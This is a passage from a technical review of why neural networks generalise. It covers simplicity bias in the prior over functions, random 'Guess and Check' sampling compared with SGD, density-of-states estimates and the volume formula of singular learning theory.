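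The networks memorise the noise because they are required to fit the labels perfectly. Buzaglo and colleagues also analyse Guess and Check with a threshold slightly above the noise rate. Suppose p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 10 per cent of labels are wrong, and the procedure accepts any network with a training error of at most 12 per cent. With about 100,000 examples, their bound guarantees a test error of at most 14 per cent on noisy labels, with 95 per cent probability. A perfect fit would lead to about 18 per cent in the networks that Harel and colleagues study. The teacher itself almost certainly meets the threshold, so Z is again at least p, and the posterior stays within 69.3 nats of the prior. Requiring a perfect fit to the same labels would increase that distance to at least 32,500 nats on average.

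## The functions a random fitting network computes

If the teacher has a large prior probability, most fitting weights are guaranteed to generalise well, but nobody can calculate that probability for the rule that labels photographs. Researchers at Oxford therefore measured prior probabilities directly, by drawing random networks, noting which function each one computed and counting how often each function came up.

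### Functions as regions of weight space

For a two-class problem on a fixed, finite list of inputs, a function is a string of labels, one per input. All the weight settings that produce the same string form one region of weight space. The function's prior probability P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from the prior fall in that region.

Suppose a random network computes function A with probability 0.02, B with probability 0.004 and C with probability 0.00001, and only B and C match all the training labels. Conditioning removes A and keeps B 400 times as probable as C, because any preference between functions that fit has to come from the prior. The evidence Z is 0.00401, so B now has probability 99.75 per cent and C has 0.25 per cent. If C is the function that generalises well, Guess and Check will rarely find it, and another training example helps only if B gets it wrong.

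### Random networks on seven bits

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured P(f) for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

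In fact some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability close to

P = 1/(r × ln 2¹²⁸) = 1/(88.7 r).

This pattern is called Zipf's law. Under it, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws, and the millionth most common about once in 89 million. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can reveal only about the first eight. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the curve.

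To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is related to file-compression methods. The algorithm cuts the string into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ 128 = 7, so repetitive strings have low complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula, gave similar results. This tendency of random weights to compute simple functions is called simplicity bias.

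*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a form of simplicity bias for a perceptron without a bias term, showing that every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. If the sizes of the seven weights are fixed and their signs are chosen at random, each of the 128 sign patterns gives a different number of inputs with a positive weighted sum, from 0 to 127. Only one function outputs no 1s, so it has probability 1/128, while all the functions with 64 ones have a combined probability of 1/128. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s grows with the number of layers.

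### What the complexity bound leaves open

Valle Pérez and colleagues relate probability to complexity through an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A standard code assigns a code word of about −log₂ P bits to a function with probability P. If a short program can compute the code from a description of the network, that program and the code word together specify the function. The function's complexity therefore exceeds −log₂ P by at most a constant, which rearranges to the bound. Since no algorithm can compute this complexity exactly, Valle Pérez and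 colleagues use the Lempel–Ziv measure instead and justify the substitution by experiment.

The argument shows that probable functions are simple, but not the converse. The bound would still hold if all 2¹²⁸ functions had the same tiny probability, so it can't prove that a network has a simplicity bias. By a related result, typical draws have probabilities close to the bound, but there may still be simple functions that random draws almost never produce.

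### How often training finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent finds a function with about the same probability as the posterior assigns to it. They trained the same network between ten thousand and a million times, each time from a new random start, and stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They recorded the labels that the network gave to a test set, usually of 100 images. They counted two runs as finding the same function if all these labels agreed, and used the share of runs that found a function to estimate its probability under training.

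In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Guess and Check would take far too long with so many labels, so Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process limit to estimate the Bayesian probabilities. For squared error, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior and converted each output to a label by its sign. For cross-entropy loss, they could not sample the posterior directly, so they estimated P(f)/Z with expectation propagation, which is less accurate.

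There were about 10³⁰ possible labellings of the test images, each counted as a different function. With squared error, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both gradient descent and the Gaussian process. The two probabilities of such a function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

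Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were almost independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. Two methods that label the clear digits correctly and are uncertain about the same few ambiguous ones will therefore agree about all the common functions, so these 913 functions are not 913 independent pieces of evidence.

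The probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and reasonably well correlated for a text-processing network on film reviews and a small network on radar data. Randomising 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels weakened the agreement considerably. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training favours functions with larger volumes when the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, and that other influences matter more when the differences are smaller.

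Details of training also changed the probabilities. With the optimiser Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 images, 2.20 per cent with 128 and 2.67 per cent with 512. Quadrupling the step size for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14 per cent and made the common functions about as frequent as with batches of 128. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches generalised better. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order. They are small compared with the 50 per cent error of a random labelling, but reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 still more than halved the error.

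### Prior probability as a predictor of generalisation

Mingard and colleagues also flipped test labels to make functions with 0 to 100 test errors, and estimated their posterior probabilities. The logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose. The fall has to be steep for functions with few errors to hold most of the probability, because only about 167,000 of the 10³⁰ labellings have three errors or fewer. If errors were nearly independent, each additional one would multiply the probability by roughly the same small factor, which would produce this pattern.

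In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed using log P(f) to predict how well a trained network generalises. Log P(f) ranks fitting functions in the same order as the posterior does. They found it a more reliable predictor for image classification than measures of flatness, which describe how slowly the loss rises around the trained weights. Calculating it requires the test images but not their true labels.

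The total probability of all the fitting functions, Z, also predicts the error through the bound given at the start. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated Z for 10,000 training images from each of three data sets, with the ten classes merged into two. The last column of this table shows how unlikely a random network is to fit the images, calculated from their bounds.

| Data set | Network | Test error after training | Bound on the error | Implied −log Z per image (nats) |
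|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 0.14 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% | 0.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 0.73 |

The bounds rank the data sets correctly but are far from tight. For the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the estimated prior assigns the true labels a lower probability than fair coin flips would, whose negative log probability is 0.69 nats per image. Yet the trained network labels about two thirds of new images correctly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels, Z fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the measured error.

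### Network width and the scale of the weights

The trained networks in these comparisons are finite, but the Bayesian probabilities describe infinitely wide ones. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to reduce the difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues had found close agreement between random finite networks and the Gaussian process, but they checked only ten MNIST images and did no conditioning. With 10,000 training examples and layers of 1,024 units, the theory of the proportional limit predicts that the hidden weights no longer follow the prior. The comparison might still work, because in that limit the hidden units can change a lot while the mean prediction hardly changes.

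The match also depends on the assumed scale of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with the Gaussian process on the seven-bit problem, using a modified gradient descent because the ordinary version often failed to fit the data. The probabilities agreed closely when the prior's standard deviation was 10 and much less well when it was 1. In the image experiments, the trained weights had a variance about ten times smaller than the prior used for the bounds. Using the measured variance raised the bounds above 50 per cent. They acknowledge that gradient descent may therefore favour good solutions more than the prior does.

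### Weakening the simplicity bias

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* changes the prior to test whether it causes good generalisation, which a correlation between prior and training can't show. The experiments use tanh networks with ten layers of width 40, again on seven-bit inputs, and raise the standard deviation σ of the initial weights from 1 to 8. Large weights make a deep tanh network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs.

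At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But after training on half of the 128 inputs, networks with σ = 8 did much worse on simple targets than networks with σ = 1. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even when a simple function is 10²⁵ times as probable as a complex one, a random network can still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K) instead, the total probability of the functions with complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K). Together, the functions of complexity 120 are then about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

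This account also gives a quantitative prediction. As in exhaustive learning, a function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, that is 4 per cent if ε is 0.05 and one in a hundred million if ε is 0.25. The group averaged this factor over the five most accurate functions found at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for three targets and several sizes of training set, although the calculation uses no information about the optimiser. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

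Raising σ also changes where training starts, which might harm generalisation for other reasons. ReLU networks provide a control, since their simplicity bias barely depends on σ. According to the group's replies in the paper's *Peer Review File*, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in the main experiment, still performed well at larger σ. This supports the explanation based on the prior. With squared error, however, a larger σ harmed both ReLU and tanh networks, so the scale of the weights can affect performance apart from simplicity bias.

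One referee objected that nobody uses such small networks on seven bits and that the results had little bearing on deep learning in general. The group replied that the network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and easily overfit, so it raises the question they wanted to answer. They added an experiment with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network again generalised on simple targets and failed on complex ones. For tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the error rose with σ and depth, as on seven bits, but the group could not calculate the likelihood factor for these larger problems.

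Another referee asked what was left to explain, since kernel theory already predicts how well very wide networks generalise. The group replied that the theory calculates the error from how well the kernel matches the target, but does not explain why the match is good for real tasks.

A strong bias also does not help if it favours the wrong functions. Mingard's thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (October 2025) reports that Zipf's law describes the priors of many architectures, including transformers. The law also describes the prior of a Gaussian process in which every pair of inputs has the same strong correlation. That prior does not encode which inputs resemble each other, so it generalises poorly on structured data.

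### Networks that are logical formulas

The thesis also describes a discrete network whose prior can be analysed by counting. Each weight into a hidden unit is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. A weight of 1 requires the input bit to be 1, −1 requires it to be 0, and 0 means the unit ignores it. Each hidden unit therefore computes one clause, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". The network outputs 1 if at least one clause is true and 0 otherwise, or the reverse if a random overall sign is negative. Every setting of the weights is thus a logical formula, and the length of a function's shortest formula of this type is the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights that can compute it.

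One hundred million random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions of four bits. Functions with short formulas were generally far more common, but Mingard found that functions with formulas of equal length differed greatly in frequency. Parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of certain bits are on, were especially rare.

In a network with 64 hidden units, the fewest that can express every function of seven bits, the parity of all seven bits is far less probable than the average function. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a clause that ignores a bit is true for some input whose output should be 0. Every active unit must therefore use all seven bits and match one of the 64 inputs whose output should be 1. Of the 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to set a unit's weights, 64 meet this condition and one more switches the unit off. The probability of parity is therefore at most (65/2,187)⁶⁴,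 or about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁸, while the average function has probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A very short computer program can compute parity, but its shortest formula in this network has 448 terms, the most that any function of seven bits needs.

Mingard sampled the posterior of such networks with 128 hidden units and up to 96 training examples. The samples eventually generalised for parities of up to four bits, but never did better than chance for six or seven. Weight decay, which penalises nonzero weights, strengthens the preference for short formulas. With weight decay, the sampler found the shortest formula for four-bit parity, which has eight clauses, but weight decay didn't help with the largest parities. For seven-bit parity, more training data lowered the test accuracy. Any two inputs that differ in a single bit have opposite parities. A network that gives similar inputs the same label will therefore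 be wrong more often as more of a test input's neighbours enter the training set.

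## Random fitting networks on image data

Mingard and colleagues had to replace the finite network with an infinitely wide one to estimate how probable a function was on photographs. With only a few training images, this approximation is unnecessary because Guess and Check can draw finite networks that fit. Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2022 and concluded that random fitting networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Three later groups tested that conclusion and got conflicting results.

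### Two versions of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis grew out of comparisons between optimisers. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an image classifier trained with 13 methods, two of which did not follow the gradient. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests that good generalisation is largely due to the shape of the loss surface. Chiang and colleagues went further and proposed that SGD finds good networks because they fill most of the low-loss volume. If this is the explanation, random fitting networks must generalise well, and SGD must do little better.

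Other researchers, including Scherlis and Belrose, use the name for claims about the volume of a single low-loss basin. The two versions can make different predictions. Suppose the fitting weights form one basin of volume 5 whose networks generalise badly and 1,000 basins of volume 1 each whose networks generalise well. A random fitting network then almost always generalises well, even though networks in the largest basin don't. Guess and Check tests only the claim about total volume, because it doesn't record which basin a draw came from.

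### Guess and Check on two classes

The original experiment, described in the talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, used LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits with more than 10,000 weights. The training set had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For Guess and Check, Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Fitting so few images doesn't guarantee that a network generalises, since the same LeNet can fit them and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

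To compare the two methods, they sorted the networks by training loss, after dividing each layer's weights by their norm so that weight scale would not affect the loss. Among networks with similar normalised loss, the random ones were about as accurate as those trained by SGD, and more accurate than linear models. Wider networks and those with lower loss were more accurate.

This result depends largely on sorting the networks by loss. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the sorting, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have a higher normalised loss. A draw from the hard-conditioned posterior is a typical fitting network, so it usually has this higher loss too. Comparing networks of equal loss therefore leaves out part of SGD's advantage.

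For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best one so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers say these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both searches move through weight space by keeping improvements, so where each one ends depends on its path as well as on volume.

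### The scale of the initial weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment in 2024 and found that the original starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and tested them on 2,008 other images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With initial weights on the usual scale, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent.

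Large initial weights stop SGD early. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2 makes the weights in each of LeNet's five layers five times larger. Leaving biases aside, this makes the outputs 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger. When a two-class network's output for the correct class exceeds the other output by m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.27 for m = 1 and two billionths for m = 20. A network with huge outputs therefore stops learning almost as soon as it gets the training labels right, often with the decision boundary close to the images.

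The scale doesn't affect Guess and Check, whose accuracy was similar for all the initialisations Peleg and Hein tried. The original agreement between the two methods came from the one scale at which SGD barely improved on its first fitting network.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images and averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy on the test set. Further training raised the average to 95 per cent. SGD moved the networks from the typical part of the fitting region to a much smaller part where networks generalise better.

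Random networks that fit 16 training examples still do far better than chance. A typical one has a test error of 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy comes only from conditioning on the labels. But SGD cuts the error to 3.7 per cent, so the optimiser's implicit bias is more than a secondary effect here. These figures are for single networks, and averaging the predictions of many posterior draws could give a better result, as it did for the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

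### Comparing networks of equal loss

Peleg and Hein tested whether Chiang and colleagues' claim about networks of equal loss holds with a fairer initialisation. They stopped SGD after one pass through the data, when its networks had normalised losses similar to those of Guess and Check. SGD's networks were still more accurate on average, both overall and at equal loss.

The normalisation also affects comparisons between networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer with M inputs, M outputs and independent weights of variance 1/M has a Frobenius norm of about √M, but it stretches an input by a factor of at most about 2 at any large width. Going from 100 units to 400 doubles the norm from 10 to 20 without making the layer more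 sensitive to its inputs. A wider network therefore needs a larger margin to reach the same normalised loss. Selecting networks by that loss can make wider ones look better even if the typical fitting network hasn't changed.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output can change as the image changes. The output divided by this constant is a lower bound on the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The constant is hard to compute for a real network, so they used the steepest slope at any training or test image, which may underestimate it. As width increased at a fixed loss, random networks improved under the first normalisation but got worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all fitting networks, which requires no normalisation.

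### Wider and deeper networks

The experiments used LeNets of different widths, with between 269 and 43,746 weights for MNIST. Similar tests used a fully connected network and a small residual network. The training sets had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. SGD improved with width in every case. Guess and Check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The share of prior draws that fitted the data also hardly changed. As width grew, SGD found networks with much larger margins, while the margins of random networks increased only slightly.

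So the benefit of width in these experiments comes from SGD. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised much better than it did with the small training sets. Narrow networks therefore have weight settings that generalise well, but SGD doesn't find them from a few images.

Adding depth made random networks generalise worse in all the main comparisons, while networks trained with SGD got worse or stayed the same. Deeper networks also fitted the training labels less often. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because both methods responded similarly. In matrix factorisation, depth helped random sampling because deep products favour low rank and the target had low rank. The effect of depth on how well random fitting networks generalise evidently varies, and Peleg and Hein suspect that depth would also help on images with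 enough data.

### Where guessing becomes impossible

Most of Peleg and Hein's training sets were tiny, but in one experiment they found random networks that fit 128 images of 0 and 7. Coin flips would get all those labels right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so random networks must produce them far more often. If a search takes at most a billion draws per success, the negative log probability of the labels is at most 0.16 nats per image on average, compared with 0.69 for coin flips.

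Most tasks are harder than telling 0 from 7. With ten classes, random guessing labels 30 images correctly once in 10³⁰ attempts and 600 images once in 10⁶⁰⁰. A network's bias towards simple functions improves these odds, but not enough to make Guess and Check practical.

The volume hypothesis doesn't require the probability of fitting, though. It concerns the relative volumes of good and bad networks among those that fit. Let g(A, Q) be the volume of weights with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. This function is called the density of states, a term from physics, where it counts the arrangements of a system at each energy. Under a uniform prior, the hard-conditioned posterior probability of test accuracy Q is

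g(100%, Q) / (sum of g(100%, q) over all q).

Multiplying every value of g by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the total volume can remain unknown.

### Wang–Landau sampling

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates the density of states with a random walk that visits rare and common states equally often. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 weight settings fit neither of two training examples, 90 fit one and 10 fit both. If the walk accepts a move with probability

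min(1, g(current state) / g(proposed state)),

it always accepts a move from the largest group to the smallest, but accepts the reverse move only once in 90 attempts. With settings proposed at random, it spends a third of its time in each group.

The difficulty is that this rule needs g, the quantity we want to estimate. The algorithm builds up an estimate as it goes, as Pakman and colleagues describe for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1:

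1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and set an update factor f to e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new network's training and test accuracies.
3. Accept or reject the new network with the rule above, using the current estimate of g.
4. Multiply the estimate for the resulting pair of accuracies by f, and add one to a count of visits to that pair.
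5. When all pairs have similar counts, for example when the smallest is at least 80 per cent of the average, reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when f is almost 1.

Each visit raises the estimate for the current pair, which makes the walk less likely to return there. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) describes how this makes the walk explore far more than independent random draws would. The walk can reach networks that fit all the labels by gaining a few correct answers at a time, whereas Guess and Check has to get them all right in a single draw. The paper estimated volumes for networks with binary weights, but only as a function of training error, so it can't show how the networks that fit perform on new data.

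*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already included test accuracy. It used a small fully connected network to classify points in a spiral pattern. Among networks with zero training error, the test accuracy with the largest volume was very high, and it rose with depth.

### Small networks in which random sampling wins

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to four tasks, including spirals, house prices and MNIST digits. The networks' weights were continuous, so they combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which moves the weights like atoms in a simulated material. They estimated volume as a function of training loss and test performance. Entropy is the logarithm of volume, so a random draw at a given training loss would typically give a high-entropy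 state.

At low training loss, these typical networks generally outperformed networks trained by SGD and similar methods. On MNIST, their accuracy was about 76 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. If it held in every setting, SGD's implicit bias would be a disadvantage.

The advantage was smaller in wide networks. It weakened on the spiral task at a width of 1,000 and nearly disappeared for house prices at a width of 100. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps SGD but not random sampling. In matrix factorisation, extra width made random sampling worse.

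A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), tested robustness instead of accuracy. High-entropy networks and networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy examples. Afterwards, the high-entropy networks still solved about 95 per cent of the original test problems, compared with about 75 per cent for the AdamW networks. The high-entropy networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, meaning that they used more independent directions.

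### Binary networks with 30 to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from differences in the amount of training data. Peleg and Hein had mostly used 32 or fewer examples, while Yang and colleagues had used more. Pakman and colleagues therefore measured g(A, Q) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes.

All the weights were +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, with one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider version had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. All were heavily overparameterised, with at least 126 weights per training image.

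To save time, they estimated volumes only for networks with at most five training mistakes and for a band of test accuracy ten percentage points wide. They chose the band by trial and error so that it contained the peak. Several walkers, one per graphics processor, explored overlapping parts of the band and sometimes exchanged networks. They combined the estimates into a single curve by matching them where the parts overlapped. Every move required evaluating all the training images and 10,000 test images again. The slowest run took 969 million moves per walker and nearly four weeks.

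To compare training with random sampling, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight for the gradient updates and uses only its sign to compute the output. They ran it with small batches (SGD) and with the full training set at every step (full-batch descent). To represent random sampling, they used the test accuracy at which the volume of fitting networks peaks. The volume falls so quickly on both sides of the peak that a random fitting network would almost certainly have close to this accuracy.

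For the base network on MNIST, random sampling scored 28.5 per cent with 30 images, 66.6 per cent with 300 and 75.0 per cent with 600. SGD scored 55.9, 78.3 and 81.7 per cent, and full-batch descent 58.7, 83.2 and 88.5 per cent. The table gives the results for all the networks as triples, for 30, 300 and 600 images.

| Data set and network | Accuracy of random sampling (%) | Lead of SGD (points) | Lead of full-batch descent (points) |
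|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 |

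Gradient training was more accurate in all 36 comparisons. Its lead shrank in all twelve series between 30 and 300 images, usually by about half or more. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in eight series and grew in four. Three of these increases were about one point or less, and the largest, for full-batch descent with the deeper network on MNIST, was 4.3 points. The accuracy of gradient training often varied by several points between runs, so the increases and some of the decreases may be noise. Pakman and colleagues write in the conference abstract that SGD's advantage "diminishes" as the data grow, but in the paper they write "generally diminishes", which fits the table better.

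Doubling the width improved random sampling by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of the six comparisons and made almost no difference in the sixth. Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect of width on Guess and Check. The extra convolutional layer helped random sampling in three comparisons and harmed it in the other three. It lowered the average accuracy of both gradient methods in all six, so their small leads over random sampling with the deeper network are partly due to worse gradient training.

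The peaks in volume also became narrower as the training set grew, for every network and both data sets. The exhaustive-learning formula suggests why. After n examples, the logarithm of the volume that remains at true accuracy Q is roughly

log(prior volume at Q) + n log Q.

The second term curves more sharply as n increases, which narrows the peak. Pakman and colleagues interpret the narrowing as the posterior concentrating on fewer functions. If the peak narrows faster than SGD's lead shrinks, networks as good as SGD's become rarer among those that fit, even though the lead is smaller.

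### Whether the amount of data explains the conflict

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. In their view, this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues.

The two MNIST experiments with about 300 images suggest that training set size isn't the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues trained on 250 images and found random sampling 8 points ahead of SGD, while Pakman and colleagues trained on 300 and found it 6.5 to 14.9 points behind. The network used by Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training example, whereas the base network of Pakman and colleagues had about 250 per example. Since Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of random sampling faded as networks got wider, the degree of overparameterisation may explain the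 conflict better than the size of the training set. Adding data to a fixed network also lowers the number of weights per example, so either explanation could account for the trend in the table.

The experiments also selected networks by different criteria. Guess and Check accepts any network that classifies every training example correctly, even if only barely. Yang and colleagues selected networks with low training loss, which excludes many of the barely correct ones if the weights can't grow freely. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower normalised loss generalised better, so the stricter criterion could favour random sampling in Yang and colleagues' later work.

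Measured in percentage points, the lead shrinks almost automatically as the data grow, because all the errors fall. The base network's weights have 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. By the counting argument that gives the standard bound for a finite list of functions, almost certainly no fitting network would have an error above 10 per cent once there were more than about 500,000 examples. Any two methods that fit the data would then be within 10 points of each other, however strong the optimiser's bias.

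This affects error ratios less. On MNIST, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full-batch descent with 30 images, 2.0 times with 300 and 2.2 times with 600. The ratio was also higher with 600 images than with 30 for the other two networks. For SGD with the base network, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell for both gradient methods and all three networks. Whether gradient descent loses its advantage therefore depends on the data set, the version of gradient descent and the measure. On MNIST, full-batch descent with 300 images was more accurate than random sampling with 600 for every network, so switching from random sampling to full-batch descent at 300 images improved accuracy more than doubling the data did.

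Binary weights are another limitation, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, provide some theory for continuous weights. They study ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from a bounded interval and kept if the outputs match all n training targets to within a tolerance τ. If a smaller network of width w and depth d approximates the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input, the probability of missing the tolerance on a new input is, up to logarithms and constants, at most

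w × d × W × D / n.

Madhow and Wang extend Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem from discrete to continuous weights. Exact copies of the small network have zero volume when weights are continuous, so they show that each copy's weights can vary slightly without changing the outputs much, which gives the set of copies a positive volume. They also cover training sets in which an adversary has changed m of the targets. The bound then rises only by a term proportional to m/n, even though the network must fit the changed targets.

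For a fixed network and a suitable target, random sampling therefore succeeds eventually, but the guarantee doesn't cover the sizes in these experiments. With 784 inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, W = 64, D = 3, w = 10, d = 2 and τ = 0.1, the bound only falls below 100 per cent after about 116,000 examples, even if we set the theorem's leading constant, which grows with the number of inputs and outputs, to 1.

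### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Pakman and colleagues claim that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias. They call a basic explanation in terms of volume "either tautological or ill-defined", because the training set alone doesn't determine which networks generalise well. If we kept the 16 training images in Peleg and Hein's experiment and reversed the label of every test image, the prior, the fitting weights and their volumes would stay the same, but the average accuracy of Guess and Check would fall from 82.8 to 17.2 per cent. Simplicity bias, by contrast, is a property of the network and its prior, and we can measure it before choosing a target.

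This argument is a convincing account of random sampling, but it still requires the labels of real images to be simple for the network. Measurements of volume can test whether they are, but can't explain why. The argument also doesn't explain why SGD does better. SGD started from random weights in the same networks and fitted the same 16 images as Guess and Check, but made fewer than a quarter as many errors. Peleg and Hein link that difference to margins, which are larger in the networks SGD finds than in a typical draw from the posterior.

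## Volumes of low-loss regions around trained networks

Guess and Check and the density of states over test accuracy treat all the fitting networks as one group, so they don't measure how much of weight space a particular trained network and its near neighbours occupy. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the volume of a low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls. It studies a fixed network as the amount of data grows, unlike the infinite-width theorems, in which the training set is fixed and network width increases.

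### The volume formula

Let K(w) be the average loss of the weights w on all possible data, minus the lowest average loss that the network can reach. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the theory's central result. As ε approaches zero, the prior volume of the weights with K(w) below ε behaves like

c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that matters much less.

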